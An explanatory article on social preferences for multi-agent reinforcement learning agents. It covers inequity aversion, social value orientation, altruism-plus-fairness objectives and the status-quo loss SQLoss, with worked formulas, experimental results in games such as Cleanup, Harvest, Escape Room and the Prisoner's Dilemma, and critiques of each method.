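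Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, expresses the balance between self and others as an angle φ. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses it as one of several social preferences for learning agents. The agent multiplies its own payoff by cos φ and the others' average payoff by sin φ, so at 0 degrees it considers only its own payoff and at 45 degrees (π/4) it weights both equally.

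In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent with an angle of more than about 27 degrees prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does. This removes the dilemma, whereas inequity aversion only turns it into a coordination problem. However, the agent cooperates even with a partner who always defects. In the ultimatum game it accepts any positive offer, since rejection would leave both players with less. An inequity-averse agent is harder to exploit in both games.

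### Does the model predict or only fit?

Because Fehr and Schmidt's model has adjustable weights for every person, it can match many results after the fact. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the inequity aversion literature as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their methods. They objected that Fehr and Schmidt treated the weights they had matched to ultimatum games as though the data had settled them, and then changed the weights in later papers, where 60 percent of people were selfish and the other 40 percent had α = 2 and β = 0.6.

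Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed the original weights were the only ones that fit, and that they had called their first test crude. They used the simpler weights in all three later papers because four types of player made the mathematics unmanageable. They also criticized Binmore and Shaked's alternative, that people bring social norms into the laboratory and adjust from there, because a theory that doesn't specify which norm applies when can accommodate any result.

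Some of the model's predictions hold whatever the weights. When nine proposers compete to make the best offer to a single responder, the model predicts that the responder gets everything. A proposer who loses the bidding faces inequality anyway, so each does better to bid slightly more and win. Roth and colleagues observed this outcome in four countries after five or six rounds. But own-payoff maximisers would bid the same way, so the result does not favour the inequity-aversion model over the own-payoff model, or the reverse.

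Experiments on employment contracts are more informative. They compare a contract in which the employer pays a generous wage up front and hopes for effort in return with one in which the employer may pay a voluntary bonus afterwards. Fehr and Schmidt report that their model favours the bonus contract for any mix of fair and selfish people, and bonus contracts made up 87.8 percent of the total in the experiment. The model's prediction was close for average effort (5.4 predicted, 5.2 observed) but too low for the average bonus (6.2 predicted, 10.4 observed). It predicted individual behaviour less well. Many employers neither kept all the money nor paid bonuses that equalised payoffs, and some responded differently to the same effort from one round to the next.

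In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims. They also pointed to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where somewhat less than half of inexperienced subjects defect but about 90 percent do after some ten trials. One would expect this decline in cooperation if people were learning to maximise their own payoffs, but also if inequity-averse players had stopped trusting each other, so it does not distinguish between the two explanations.

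The formula seems better at describing average behaviour in familiar games than at predicting what a particular person will do in a new one. The shift in α between tasks supports this, since a fixed trait should not change so much with the experiment. This weakens the case for inequity aversion as a full explanation of human cooperation, but designers can still use the formula in an agent, where they set the weights.

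Computer scientists including Katja Verbeeck, Ann Nowé, Steven de Jong and Karl Tuyls began building inequity-averse learning agents in the 2000s. Hughes and colleagues later noted that the inequity-aversion formula applies directly only to stateless games, where nothing carries over from one round to the next. In the games Harvest and Cleanup, agents collect apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at any single step is a poor way to tell who is ahead.

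## Inequity aversion in agents that learn over time

Suppose agent A eats an apple at step 1, nobody eats at step 2, and agent B eats an apple at step 3. They end up equal. But if Fehr and Schmidt's formula is applied to each step's rewards separately, A is one apple ahead at step 1 and one behind at step 3. At step 2 there is no measured inequality, because both rewards are zero, although A has eaten and B has not. Comparing totals at the end of the episode would avoid these mistakes, but the penalty could then arrive as much as 1,000 steps after the behaviour that caused it, when the agent could hardly tell which action to change.

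### A running sum that fades

Hughes and colleagues compare running sums instead. Each agent's sum grows with every reward and shrinks a little at every step, so that old rewards gradually stop counting:

e_i^t = γλ e_i^{t−1} + r_i^t

Here r_i^t is agent i's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. The agent then learns from the reward

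u_i^t = r_i^t − (α_i / (N−1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(e_j^t − e_i^t, 0) − (β_i / (N−1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(e_i^t − e_j^t, 0)

This version follows Demir and colleagues because the original paper misprints an index in the β term. The first term is the current step's reward, and only the comparisons use running sums.

The table works through the example with γλ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, weights close to the human averages.

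| Step | Who eats | A's running sum | B's running sum | Reward A learns from | Reward B learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.70 | −0.5 × 1 = −0.50 |
| 2 | nobody | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 × 0.9 = −0.27 | −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45 |
| 3 | B | 0.81 | 1 | −0.5 × 0.19 = −0.095 | 1 − 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.943 |

A's lead now carries over into step 2 and nearly disappears at step 3, when B catches up. The remaining gap of 0.19 comes from the fading. When two agents have eaten the same amount, the one that ate last counts as slightly ahead.

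The same weight has a larger effect here than in a one-shot game, because the agent is penalized for the same lead at every step until it fades. If B never ate, A's penalties for its single apple would add up to 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3 points before discounting, for an apple worth 1 point. At this rate of fading, any β above 0.1 would make the apple not worth eating. A designer therefore cannot simply copy the weights that economists have measured in people. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5, far above the human average, and β = 0.05, far below it. Even 0.05 may be a strong aversion, since with γλ at 0.95 the penalties for one apple would add up to 1 point.

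### What the agents did in 2018

To check that the extended formula still reproduced laboratory behaviour, Hughes and colleagues built three small games modelled on the dictator game. Two agents sit in separate rooms with apples and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the button sends all of an agent's uneaten apples to the other room. In another, an agent with twice as many apples as its neighbour can press a button that gives the neighbour more apples without losing any of its own. In the third, the agent with fewer apples can destroy its neighbour's uneaten apples.

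Agents that maximised only their own payoff did not press the buttons, as theory predicts. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed the giving buttons significantly more often, even when giving could only reduce their own payoff. Agents that disliked being behind destroyed their neighbour's apples, even though they gained nothing by it.

The main experiments used groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, and dislike of being ahead had almost the opposite effect to dislike of being behind. In Cleanup, groups that disliked being ahead achieved a high collective return without relying on fines, with two agents consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. But most of the group had to share this dislike, because agents that maximised their own payoff could benefit from the work of the few that had it. Dislike of being behind did not improve cooperation in Cleanup.

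In Harvest, making all five agents dislike being ahead helped only slightly. Making just one of the five dislike being behind helped much more, because that agent fined the others when they ate apples too fast, and they learned to hold back. The group ate far more apples than agents that maximised only their own payoff, but it lost much of the gain to fines, since each fine took as much reward from the group as 51 apples would add.

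Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for others to eat. Fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone. Who is ahead depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly, so dislike of being ahead gives a noisy signal. A fine, by contrast, punishes an agent when and where it overeats.

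One anonymous reviewer of Hughes and colleagues' paper thought the results looked cherry-picked and doubted that they would extend beyond the chosen games and settings. After reading the reply, the reviewer was persuaded that the method could apply to many problems and raised the paper's score. Later experiments partly support both views.

### The credit-assignment account

Selfishness is hard to unlearn in these games partly because the harm comes late. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a point immediately but loses the apples that would have grown there over the following hundreds of steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5 percent of an immediate one, and by then the other agents have affected the return in many ways. This makes credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a later reward, difficult.

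Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion makes this task easier by giving the agent early feedback. An agent that grabs apples immediately pulls ahead of the others, so if it dislikes being ahead, it is penalised within a step or two. If the others dislike being behind, they notice the gap just as quickly and fine the agent. In both cases, the agent can learn to stop without connecting its behaviour to the empty orchard.

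To test this, they delayed the intrinsic reward. In Cleanup, delaying the penalty for being ahead removed its benefit. In Harvest, effective policing emerged only when the penalty for being behind coincided with the overeating. So the timing of the signal matters, but the test does not show that inequity aversion works only by improving credit assignment. Inequity aversion also changes which outcomes the agents prefer, and a late penalty would be harder to learn from even if that were its only effect.

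### How the payoffs change

Hughes and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why each dislike succeeds in one game and not the other. Take a large group of N agents, of whom x cooperate. In the short term, before any damage shows, a cooperator gets c and a defector gets a larger amount d, however many others cooperate. The group's average is therefore

d − (d − c) x/N

A defector is ahead of this average by (d − c) x/N. If it dislikes being ahead with weight β, its payoff falls to

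d − β (d − c) x/N

The more agents cooperate, the further ahead a defector is and the more it loses through inequity aversion. Defecting is better in the short term until the cooperating share x/N exceeds 1/β. Above that share, cooperating is better even in the short term, and cooperation sustains itself.

Since x/N cannot exceed 1, this works only if β is above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt do not allow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a β of 1/3 was enough because defecting also hurt the other player, which made the gap between them three times as large as the defector's gain. Here defecting hurts nobody in the short term, so the gap equals the gain. The running sum can avoid this limit because it penalizes the same lead repeatedly, so even a small β can have the effect of a weight above 1.

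Dislike of being behind works through fines. It lowers a cooperator's payoff, but it also gives cooperators a reason to fine whoever is ahead. Suppose that envy and fines together cost a cooperator k_C, and a defector k_D, for every point by which cooperators fall short of the average. Cooperating is then better when

(k_D − k_C)(1 − x/N) > 1

This condition is easiest to satisfy when few agents cooperate, because the shortfall and the fines are then largest. As more agents cooperate, the fines shrink and defecting becomes the better choice again, so the group settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors. If k_D exceeds k_C by 2, half the group cooperates.

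This fits the results if agents start out differently in the two games. In Cleanup, early training produces several cooperators, enough for a dislike of being ahead to have an effect. In Harvest, agents first learn to overeat, and fines work best at that stage.

The argument depends on fines falling mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues suggest this might happen because staying out of a fining agent's way may itself mean eating less, and because agents that fine others avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation. The straight-line payoffs, which puzzled the reviewer who had suspected cherry-picking, are also a simplification, because over a whole episode of Cleanup one more cleaner can determine whether there are any apples.

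### Learning without seeing others' rewards

The 2018 method requires every agent to know all the other agents' running sums. Agents outside a simulation rarely have that information. For example, cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested agents that have to estimate how others are doing.

During training, each agent receives what the others observed and did, but not their rewards. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from its own experience, then applies the model to the others' experience. For example, if an agent has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 point, it estimates that another agent gets 1 point for eating one. These estimates match the true rewards only if all agents get the same reward for the same event, as in the main experiments.

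Mohamed and colleagues also changed how an agent judges who is ahead. A running sum counts only what an agent has already earned, so an agent that has just cleaned the river appears to be behind, even though apples are about to grow. Their look-ahead adds an estimate of what the other agent is about to earn, which the agent calculates as the reward it would expect in the other's position.

The researchers trained agents in three games: a version of Cleanup with five agents, a version of Harvest with seven, and Escape Room. They chose the settings for each method using three random seeds, which fix the chance events in a training run, and then trained each method from scratch on eight new seeds. The comparison included purely benevolent agents, which gain whenever the others' average outcome rises, regardless of who is ahead. The table gives the average results for Cleanup. If all five agents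 cleaned equally, the two poorest would do 40 percent of the cleaning.

| Agents in Cleanup | Collective return | Poorest agent's return | Cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-payoff maximisers | 248 | 5 | not reported |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 96% |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | at least 71% |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 51% |

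A designer who looked only at collective return would have chosen the group that split into eaters and cleaners, which had the highest return. Its richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while its poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards produced about 12 percent less on average, a difference well within the uncertainty of the results. But they shared the apples and the work almost equally, and their poorest agent earned nearly as much as the average member.

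Surprisingly, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten look too far ahead of one that is cleaning. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents given the true rewards stopped eating, so tuning led to a weak penalty.

However, the agents with estimated rewards also had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their return in the five-agent game, so little of their advantage can be attributed to the estimates. The results for other group sizes are mixed. With three agents, true rewards gave a higher return than estimated rewards, 820 against 664. With seven, estimated rewards gave 1,069 even without the look-ahead, while true rewards gave only 345. Mohamed and colleagues say that they have not tested their explanation directly, and the methods they compared also differed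 in their weights.

Their tuning does support the 2018 finding that dislike of being behind contributes little or nothing to cleaning. In Cleanup with three agents, every inequity-averse method did best with α at zero, and with seven agents the best α was at most 0.003.

Where the designer puts inequity aversion also mattered. Mohamed and colleagues tried leaving the reward unchanged and using the comparisons only to decide how strongly each update reinforced an action. This cut the inequity-averse agents' return to 590 in Cleanup, and they achieved nothing in Escape Room. When the penalty is part of the reward, being ahead lowers the agent's return, so it can learn to avoid being ahead. It has no such incentive when the comparisons affect only the strength of the updates. Benevolence, which involves no comparison, worked well when applied to the updates.

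### Unfairness across episodes

In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time to open a door. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls the lever, and each agent at the door earns 10 when it opens. The best possible total is 17, with two agents leaving and three pulling the lever. Agents that maximised only their own payoff earned about zero, because pulling the lever benefits only other agents. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 with either true or estimated rewards, but the same two agents left in every episode while the other three pulled the lever.

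The running sum cannot correct this, because it restarts with each episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, and made further gains worth less to an agent that had been ahead. The agents then shared the lever, and the worst-off one gained an average of 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1.

The collective return fell to about 13, however, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step about 35 percent of the time, and exactly three did so in only 18 percent of episodes, as expected if they chose independently. Giving them a shared record of the true returns did not help, so poor estimates were not the cause.

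### When envy leads to fights

In Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards did far worse than own-payoff maximisers, with a mean collective return of −1,935 compared with 211. Apples only add to the total, so the negative return must come from fines. Mohamed and colleagues report that the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

The runs differed widely, which the average doesn't show. The 95 percent interval around it is plus or minus 4,576, as it would be if seven of the eight groups finished near zero and one near −15,500. Losing that much would take about 300 hits in an episode. The collapse into fighting may therefore have happened in a single group, but the other groups apparently gathered very little.

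Fights can escalate because a hit takes 50 points from its target, leaving it far behind everyone else. If the target also dislikes being behind, it has a reason to fire back. Whether an agent can benefit from fining another depends on the weights and on how many points it loses by doing so.

The agents with estimated rewards avoided this, but mainly because tuning had given them a weaker dislike of being behind. Their return of 271 was only a little above that of own-payoff maximisers, and their poorest agent earned almost nothing. A control group that only rescaled its own rewards, with no information about anyone else, reached 302, and its poorest agent earned 31. Among agents that cared only about others' gains, benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most, 657 apples, but a single agent ate about 560 of them.

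These results are much less favourable to inequity aversion in Harvest than the 2018 results. The two experiments differed in the number of agents, the map, the learning algorithm and how much of the map agents could see, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain. But the later agents faced the same fines, and their dislike of being behind did not lead them to police effectively. The success of a single fining agent in 2018 may have depended heavily on the set-up.

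### The effect of a partial view

In the experiments above, Mohamed and colleagues' agents could see the whole map. When each could see only the 15-by-15 window around itself, the inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and the look-ahead performed far worse. In Cleanup, their return fell from 1,353 to zero. Agents with a memory of past steps reached only about 400.

The look-ahead caused the failure. The reward estimates still matched the true rewards almost as well as before, with a correlation between 0.98 and 0.99. Removing the look-ahead from the same agents raised their return from zero to 111. Agents with true rewards reached 573 without the look-ahead and zero with it. To use the look-ahead, an agent must judge how promising another agent's position is, and with a small window it must do so from a view of the map that it may never have had itself. If it overestimates its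 own lead, it gives up apples to close a gap that does not exist.

Benevolent agents, which do not compare outcomes, still produced about 1,280 when they used their estimates in the policy update. Inequity aversion is more fragile because even a small error about who is ahead can shift a penalty from one agent to another.

Estimated rewards can also differ from true ones because agents want different things. In one test, two of the five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, and each agent estimated the others' rewards using its own values. The poorest of these inequity-averse agents still did better than the poorest of those given the true rewards (224 against 117). But no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. Comparing outcomes is harder still when agents have different roles, so that equal effort brings unequal rewards.

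### Combining fairness with altruism

Hughes and colleagues listed the running sum's bias towards the past as a limitation of their method, since judging by outcomes rather than predictions works poorly where luck plays a large part. One way to correct this bias is to predict what others will earn. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) drop the running sum and compare future returns instead. They also combine fairness with altruism, a direct concern for others' gains. The paper is dated 2022 but appeared online in July 2026.

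For two agents with positive returns, where R_self is an agent's own return from the present step onward and R_other is its partner's, the utility is

u = (w R_self^p + (1 − w) R_other^p)^{1/p}

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how selfish the agent is, and p, which is at most 1, sets how much the agent cares about fairness. At p = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average and inequality does not matter. The lower p is, the more the result depends on whichever agent has less. Wei and colleagues handle negative returns with a separate term of the same form.

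The Cleanup experiments used w = 0.3 and p = 0.2, so the agent gives its partner's return more than twice the weight of its own. The table shows what this means for dividing ten points.

| Division (self, other) | Altruism alone (p = 1) | Altruism and fairness (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 10 | 7 | 1.68 |

An agent with altruism alone would rather give everything away than share equally. Adding fairness makes the even split by far the best of the three options. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this formula rewards an agent for its partner's gains even when the partner is already ahead, as long as the agent's own return stays the same.

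The utility replaces the return in the policy-gradient update, so training reinforces an action according to the rewards both agents receive from then on. If one agent cleans and the other later eats the apples that grow, the cleaning gets some of the credit. With a running sum of rewards, the cleaner would get no credit until it had eaten.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times with each method in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs with the combined objective, in two with inequity aversion alone, and in none when the agents maximised either their own reward or a common one. The collective return per step was 0.31 with the combined objective, 0.18 with a common reward, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 when agents maximised their own reward. When the beam always worked, the advantage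 was smaller, with both agents cleaning in six of ten runs with the combined objective and three with inequity aversion.

The comparison may have put inequity aversion at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues describe the inequity-averse agents as comparing rewards at the previous time step. If this is literally true, the agents lacked the running sum and had the problem that Hughes and colleagues set out to fix. The new method also differs from inequity aversion both in adding altruism and in looking forward instead of back, and no experiment separated the effects of these two changes.

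The experiments varied altruism and fairness separately. In Cleanup, stronger altruism led the pair to clean more, though extreme altruism made the work and the rewards very unequal. Stronger fairness hardly changed the total amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, altruism prevented the agents from eating all the apples. Fairness made no significant difference in groups of five except at an extreme setting, and even then it did not fully prevent the problem. Two agents in Harvest tended to end up nearly equal whatever their objective, even when they ate all the apples, so there was little inequality for a fairness objective to correct.

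## Status-quo bias as a training loss

An inequity-averse agent has to know or estimate how other agents are doing, and a small error about who is ahead can undo the benefit. But an agent can apply a status-quo bias using only its own last action and the reward that followed. Badjatiya and colleagues proposed a training loss based on this bias in 2020. In a later version of the work, they cited research on people's tendency to keep what they already have.

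### How people treat what they already have

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about personal, business and policy decisions. In one question, the student has inherited money and chooses between four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance is cash. In the others, much of it is already in one of the four investments, and the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. For most options across the questionnaire, students chose the option most often when it was the status quo and least often when another option was the status quo.

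In the pooled answers, if a share n of students choose an option when there is no status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83n choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83n choose it when another option is. Two equally popular options would therefore split 59 to 41 in favour of the status quo. An option that 90 percent of people would choose without a status quo gains only a point or two from being the status quo.

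Another question measured the bias in rent. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better-placed one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Those who started in the newer building wanted an average rent cut of 22.4 percent to leave it, while those who started in the older one would pay a premium equivalent to only 10.1 percent to move to the newer one.

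A question about leasing aircraft is closest to a repeated game, because the students created their own status quo. They chose a fleet for one year and then, after a new economic forecast, chose one for the next year, with no charge for changing it. In the version with the clearest result, 87 percent leased a large fleet in the first year when the forecast was good, but only 66 percent leased one in the second year when a good forecast followed a bad one. Two of the four versions showed no significant effect.

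No money depended on these answers, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. Only about 3 percent of Harvard employees changed their health plan each year. That could reflect stable tastes rather than bias, so they compared long-serving employees with new ones of the same age. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43 percent of employees who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23 percent of new enrollees. Employees would have had to switch about ten times as often to bring the long-serving group's choices close to the newcomers'. They did switch readily when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its own plan, with 466 of its members transferring in a single year.

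Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, registered their plans in advance and repeated four questions from the 1988 study with 311 and then 316 online participants. They found good support for the bias in three questions, about a road-safety budget, investments and college jobs. The effect was strongest for the budget, where the odds of choosing any given option were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the status quo as when another option was. The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, showed no consistent effect, although the 1988 study had found one.

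### Three explanations

The car question may have failed because changing the colour costs nothing and carries no risk. By contrast, someone who turns down a job at another college may be thinking about having to move house and make new friends, even if the question doesn't mention it. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a sensible response to switching costs that people read into the question. But Xiao and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser had ruled out such costs in their descriptions and still found the bias.

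Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler proposed that status-quo bias comes from loss aversion, with people judging losses against the present state. In their 1991 review, they linked the bias to the finding that people who own a mug demand more to sell it than others will pay for it.

The third explanation is regret. People often regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by acting than if they let it happen, so they leave things alone. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron argued in 1992 that what looks like attachment to the status quo is partly a preference for doing nothing.

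These explanations would lead a designer to build different agents. Switching costs could go into the reward without adding any bias. Loss aversion requires a reference point and an extra weight on losses. The preference for doing nothing is hard to apply to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player has to choose a move every round and repeating the last one is as much an action as changing it. Xiao and colleagues think several causes operate together, and status-quo bias, unlike inequity aversion, has no agreed formula to copy.

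### Imagining the last round again

Badjatiya and colleagues' status-quo loss, SQLoss, takes a simpler approach. At step t of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has just played u_{t−1} and received r_{t−1}. SQLoss adds an imagined stretch of κ (kappa) rounds in which both players repeat their last moves and the agent receives r_{t−1} each time, before the real game continues. During training, the agent draws κ at random from 1 to 10 at each step.

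The first imagined round counts in full, the next is discounted by γ, the one after by γ², and so on for κ rounds. These weights add up to (1 − γ^κ)/(1 − γ). The real future begins κ rounds late, so its weight falls to γ^κ. The imagined return is therefore

R̂_t = ((1 − γ^κ) / (1 − γ)) r_{t−1} + γ^κ R_t

where R_t is the ordinary return from step t onward. With γ = 0.96 and κ = 10, the last reward counts about 8.4 times and the real future is scaled by about 0.66.

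Training combines the ordinary policy gradient with a second part that uses the imagined return:

E[ Σ_t γ^t { c_1 (R_t − b(s_t)) ∇ log π(u_t | s_t) + c_2 (R̂_t − b(s_t)) ∇ log π(u_{t−1} | s_t) } ]

The weights c_1 and c_2 set the balance between the ordinary and imagined parts of the loss. The ordinary part adjusts the probability of the action the agent took at step t. The imagined part raises the probability of repeating the agent's previous action if the imagined return is above the baseline b, and lowers it if the return is below b.

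The imagined part misrepresents the agent's prospects by design. The agent's partner may not repeat its last move, and the action credited with the real future that follows may not be the one that led to it.

### What the imagined rounds encourage

The effect depends on what the agent expected. Suppose that the baseline equals the real return the agent expects, and call the average reward per round behind that expectation v. If the future turns out as expected, the imagined part simplifies to

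R̂_t − b = ((1 − γ^κ) / (1 − γ)) (r_{t−1} − v)

The agent therefore becomes more likely to repeat its last move if the last reward was better than it expects on average, and less likely if it was worse.

Early in training, when both players choose more or less at random, the average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma is −1.5. The table shows the effect of ten imagined rounds at that stage.

| Agent's last move, partner's last move | Last reward | Contribution of the imagined rounds | Imagined return minus baseline | Effect on the agent |
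|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defected, cooperated | 0 | 0 | +12.6 | More likely to defect again |
| Cooperated, cooperated | −1 | −8.4 | +4.2 | More likely to cooperate again |
| Defected, defected | −2 | −16.8 | −4.2 | Less likely to defect again |
| Cooperated, defected | −3 | −25.1 | −12.6 | Less likely to cooperate again |

The status-quo loss most strongly encourages an agent to continue when it has just exploited its partner, because the future it imagines includes no retaliation. If the partner kept cooperating, the exploitation would continue.

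Cooperation therefore depends on how the victim of a defection responds. An agent that has just received −3 trains on ten more imagined rounds with the same outcome, so it learns to defect. The exploiter's reward then falls from 0 to −2, and both agents do worse than expected, so both become less likely to defect again. If both switch to cooperation at the same time, each gets −1, which is better than expected, and the imagined rounds now reinforce cooperation. If only one switches, it becomes the next victim and learns to defect again.

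This pattern amounts to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 1993 that it could outperform tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The formula also implies that the push away from mutual defection lasts only while the agents expect more than −2 per round. Once they have defected for long enough to expect nothing better, the last reward equals the average and the imagined part of the loss no longer changes their behaviour. SQLoss may therefore keep agents from settling into mutual defection but be unable to get them out of it once they have settled.

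### Results in simple games

Badjatiya and colleagues trained pairs of agents 20 times with each method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with every method at first drifted towards defection. Those that maximised only their own payoff continued to do so and ended at −2.0 per round. LOLA agents, which account for how their partner will learn, reached −1.2, a little below the −1.06 that Foerster and colleagues had reported. With SQLoss, scores dipped briefly and then rose to −1.0, which is full cooperation, and hardly varied between runs.

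Agents that imagined longer repeats started to cooperate sooner, but raising the maximum κ above about 10 brought little further gain. The earlier cooperation fits the formula, in which a larger κ gives the last reward more weight.

SQLoss also did well in Stag Hunt, where the agents coordinated on the better outcome, and in Matching Pennies. In Matching Pennies, one player wins a point if the two coins match and the other wins it if they differ, so any predictable player can be exploited. Under the other two methods, one agent often came to exploit the other consistently. SQLoss agents averaged close to zero, and Badjatiya and colleagues concluded that they had learned to randomise. But the average score does not show that the agents had become hard to exploit, because two agents that followed win-stay, lose-shift exactly would also average about zero. They would cycle through all four combinations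 of heads and tails, each winning every other round, and an opponent who noticed the cycle could beat them every time.

A later paper, *Status-quo policy gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022), adds the game of Chicken, again with scores close to the best possible.

### Reducing a larger game to two moves

SQLoss needs a game with exactly two actions, usually cooperating and defecting. If an exploited agent becomes less likely to cooperate, it must become more likely to defect because it has no other option. In a game with five or six actions, it would learn from a bad result which action to avoid but not which to take instead.

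The two-action requirement rules out the ordinary Coin Game, where agents move one square at a time and a single step is neither cooperative nor selfish. Badjatiya and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage, GameDistill, which extracts two complete policies from the game and lets the agent choose between them.

GameDistill first has untrained agents play at random and stores the steps leading up to each reward. A neural network then learns to predict from each stored sequence what both agents earned and which colour of coin was taken. To do this well, it has to represent the features of the sequence that affect the rewards. A standard clustering method sorts these representations into two groups, which correspond to taking one's own coins and taking the partner's. A separate network for each group then learns which step to take next. Badjatiya and colleagues call these two networks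 oracles.

The extraction worked well. A red agent left alone in the game and forced to follow the cooperative oracle picked up only 8.4 percent of the blue coins, compared with 99.4 percent under the selfish oracle.

During the actual game, the agent chose at every step which oracle to follow, and SQLoss adjusted that choice. Nearly all the coins that agents trained this way took were their own colour. Selfish learners took both colours equally often, and LOLA agents were in between.

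However, much of the difficulty of the Coin Game is learning which coins to leave, and GameDistill had already solved that part. In a control in the 2022 paper, LOLA agents also received the oracles. They cooperated more than LOLA agents without oracles but less than SQLoss agents, so the original advantage came partly from simplifying the game and partly from the loss.

It is also unclear how far the method would extend to other games. The designer has to decide in advance that there are two kinds of behaviour to find. GameDistill learns only from sequences that end in a reward, and in Cleanup no apples grow until somebody has cleaned the river, so agents playing at random would produce few useful examples. Badjatiya and colleagues did not report results for Cleanup or Harvest, the games in which researchers have studied inequity aversion most closely.

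### Four drivers and a shortcut

Badjatiya and colleagues tested SQLoss with more than two agents in a game based on Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network makes everyone's journey slower. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) describes a standard version. Each of two routes has one stretch that always takes 1 unit of time and another whose travel time equals the share of drivers using it. A shortcut that takes no time connects the two congestible stretches, so drivers who use it avoid both fixed ones.

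If four drivers split evenly between the ordinary routes, each has a travel time of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A driver who switches to the shortcut reduces that to 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so each driver has a reason to switch. But when all four take the shortcut, each has a travel time of 2, and no single driver can do better by changing routes.

The 2022 paper reports that four agents trained with SQLoss learned to cooperate in its version of this game. This is evidence that the method can work with more than two agents, but not necessarily that cooperation required the bias. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), 100 agents with no status-quo loss kept a running estimate of how well each route had worked for them, and ended up with much better journeys than at the equilibrium where everyone takes the shortcut. Selfish learners do not always settle at the equilibrium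 that theory predicts, so results from this game mean little without a selfish control group using the same learning algorithm.

### Partners that never change

Badjatiya and colleagues also trained an SQLoss agent in the Coin Game with a partner that always defected. The agent learned to defect, which protected it from exploitation. Another agent, trained with a partner that always cooperated, learned to defect too.

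The formula for the imagined rounds predicts both results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a constant defector, the agent gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so it moves away from cooperation. Against a constant cooperator, it gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it has an incentive to keep defecting, and the cooperator never retaliates. The ordinary part of the gradient also pushes toward defection in both cases.

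SQLoss therefore helps two learners reach an arrangement that benefits both, but the arrangement holds only if each can make the other worse off. It does not make an agent considerate. By contrast, an inequity-averse agent with a β above 1/3 would cooperate with the constant cooperator, because its objective penalizes the lead it would gain by defecting.

In both tests, the agent learned from the start opposite a partner with a fixed policy, so the tests do not show how an agent that had already learned to cooperate would treat a defector it first met after training.

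### Whether this is the human bias

In 2020, Badjatiya and colleagues described SQLoss as encouraging an agent to stick to the status quo instead of repeatedly changing its policy. The 2022 paper describes the human bias more specifically, as a preference for the current state as long as that state is not harmful. It describes SQLoss as encouraging agents to stick to past actions that did not cause them significant harm.

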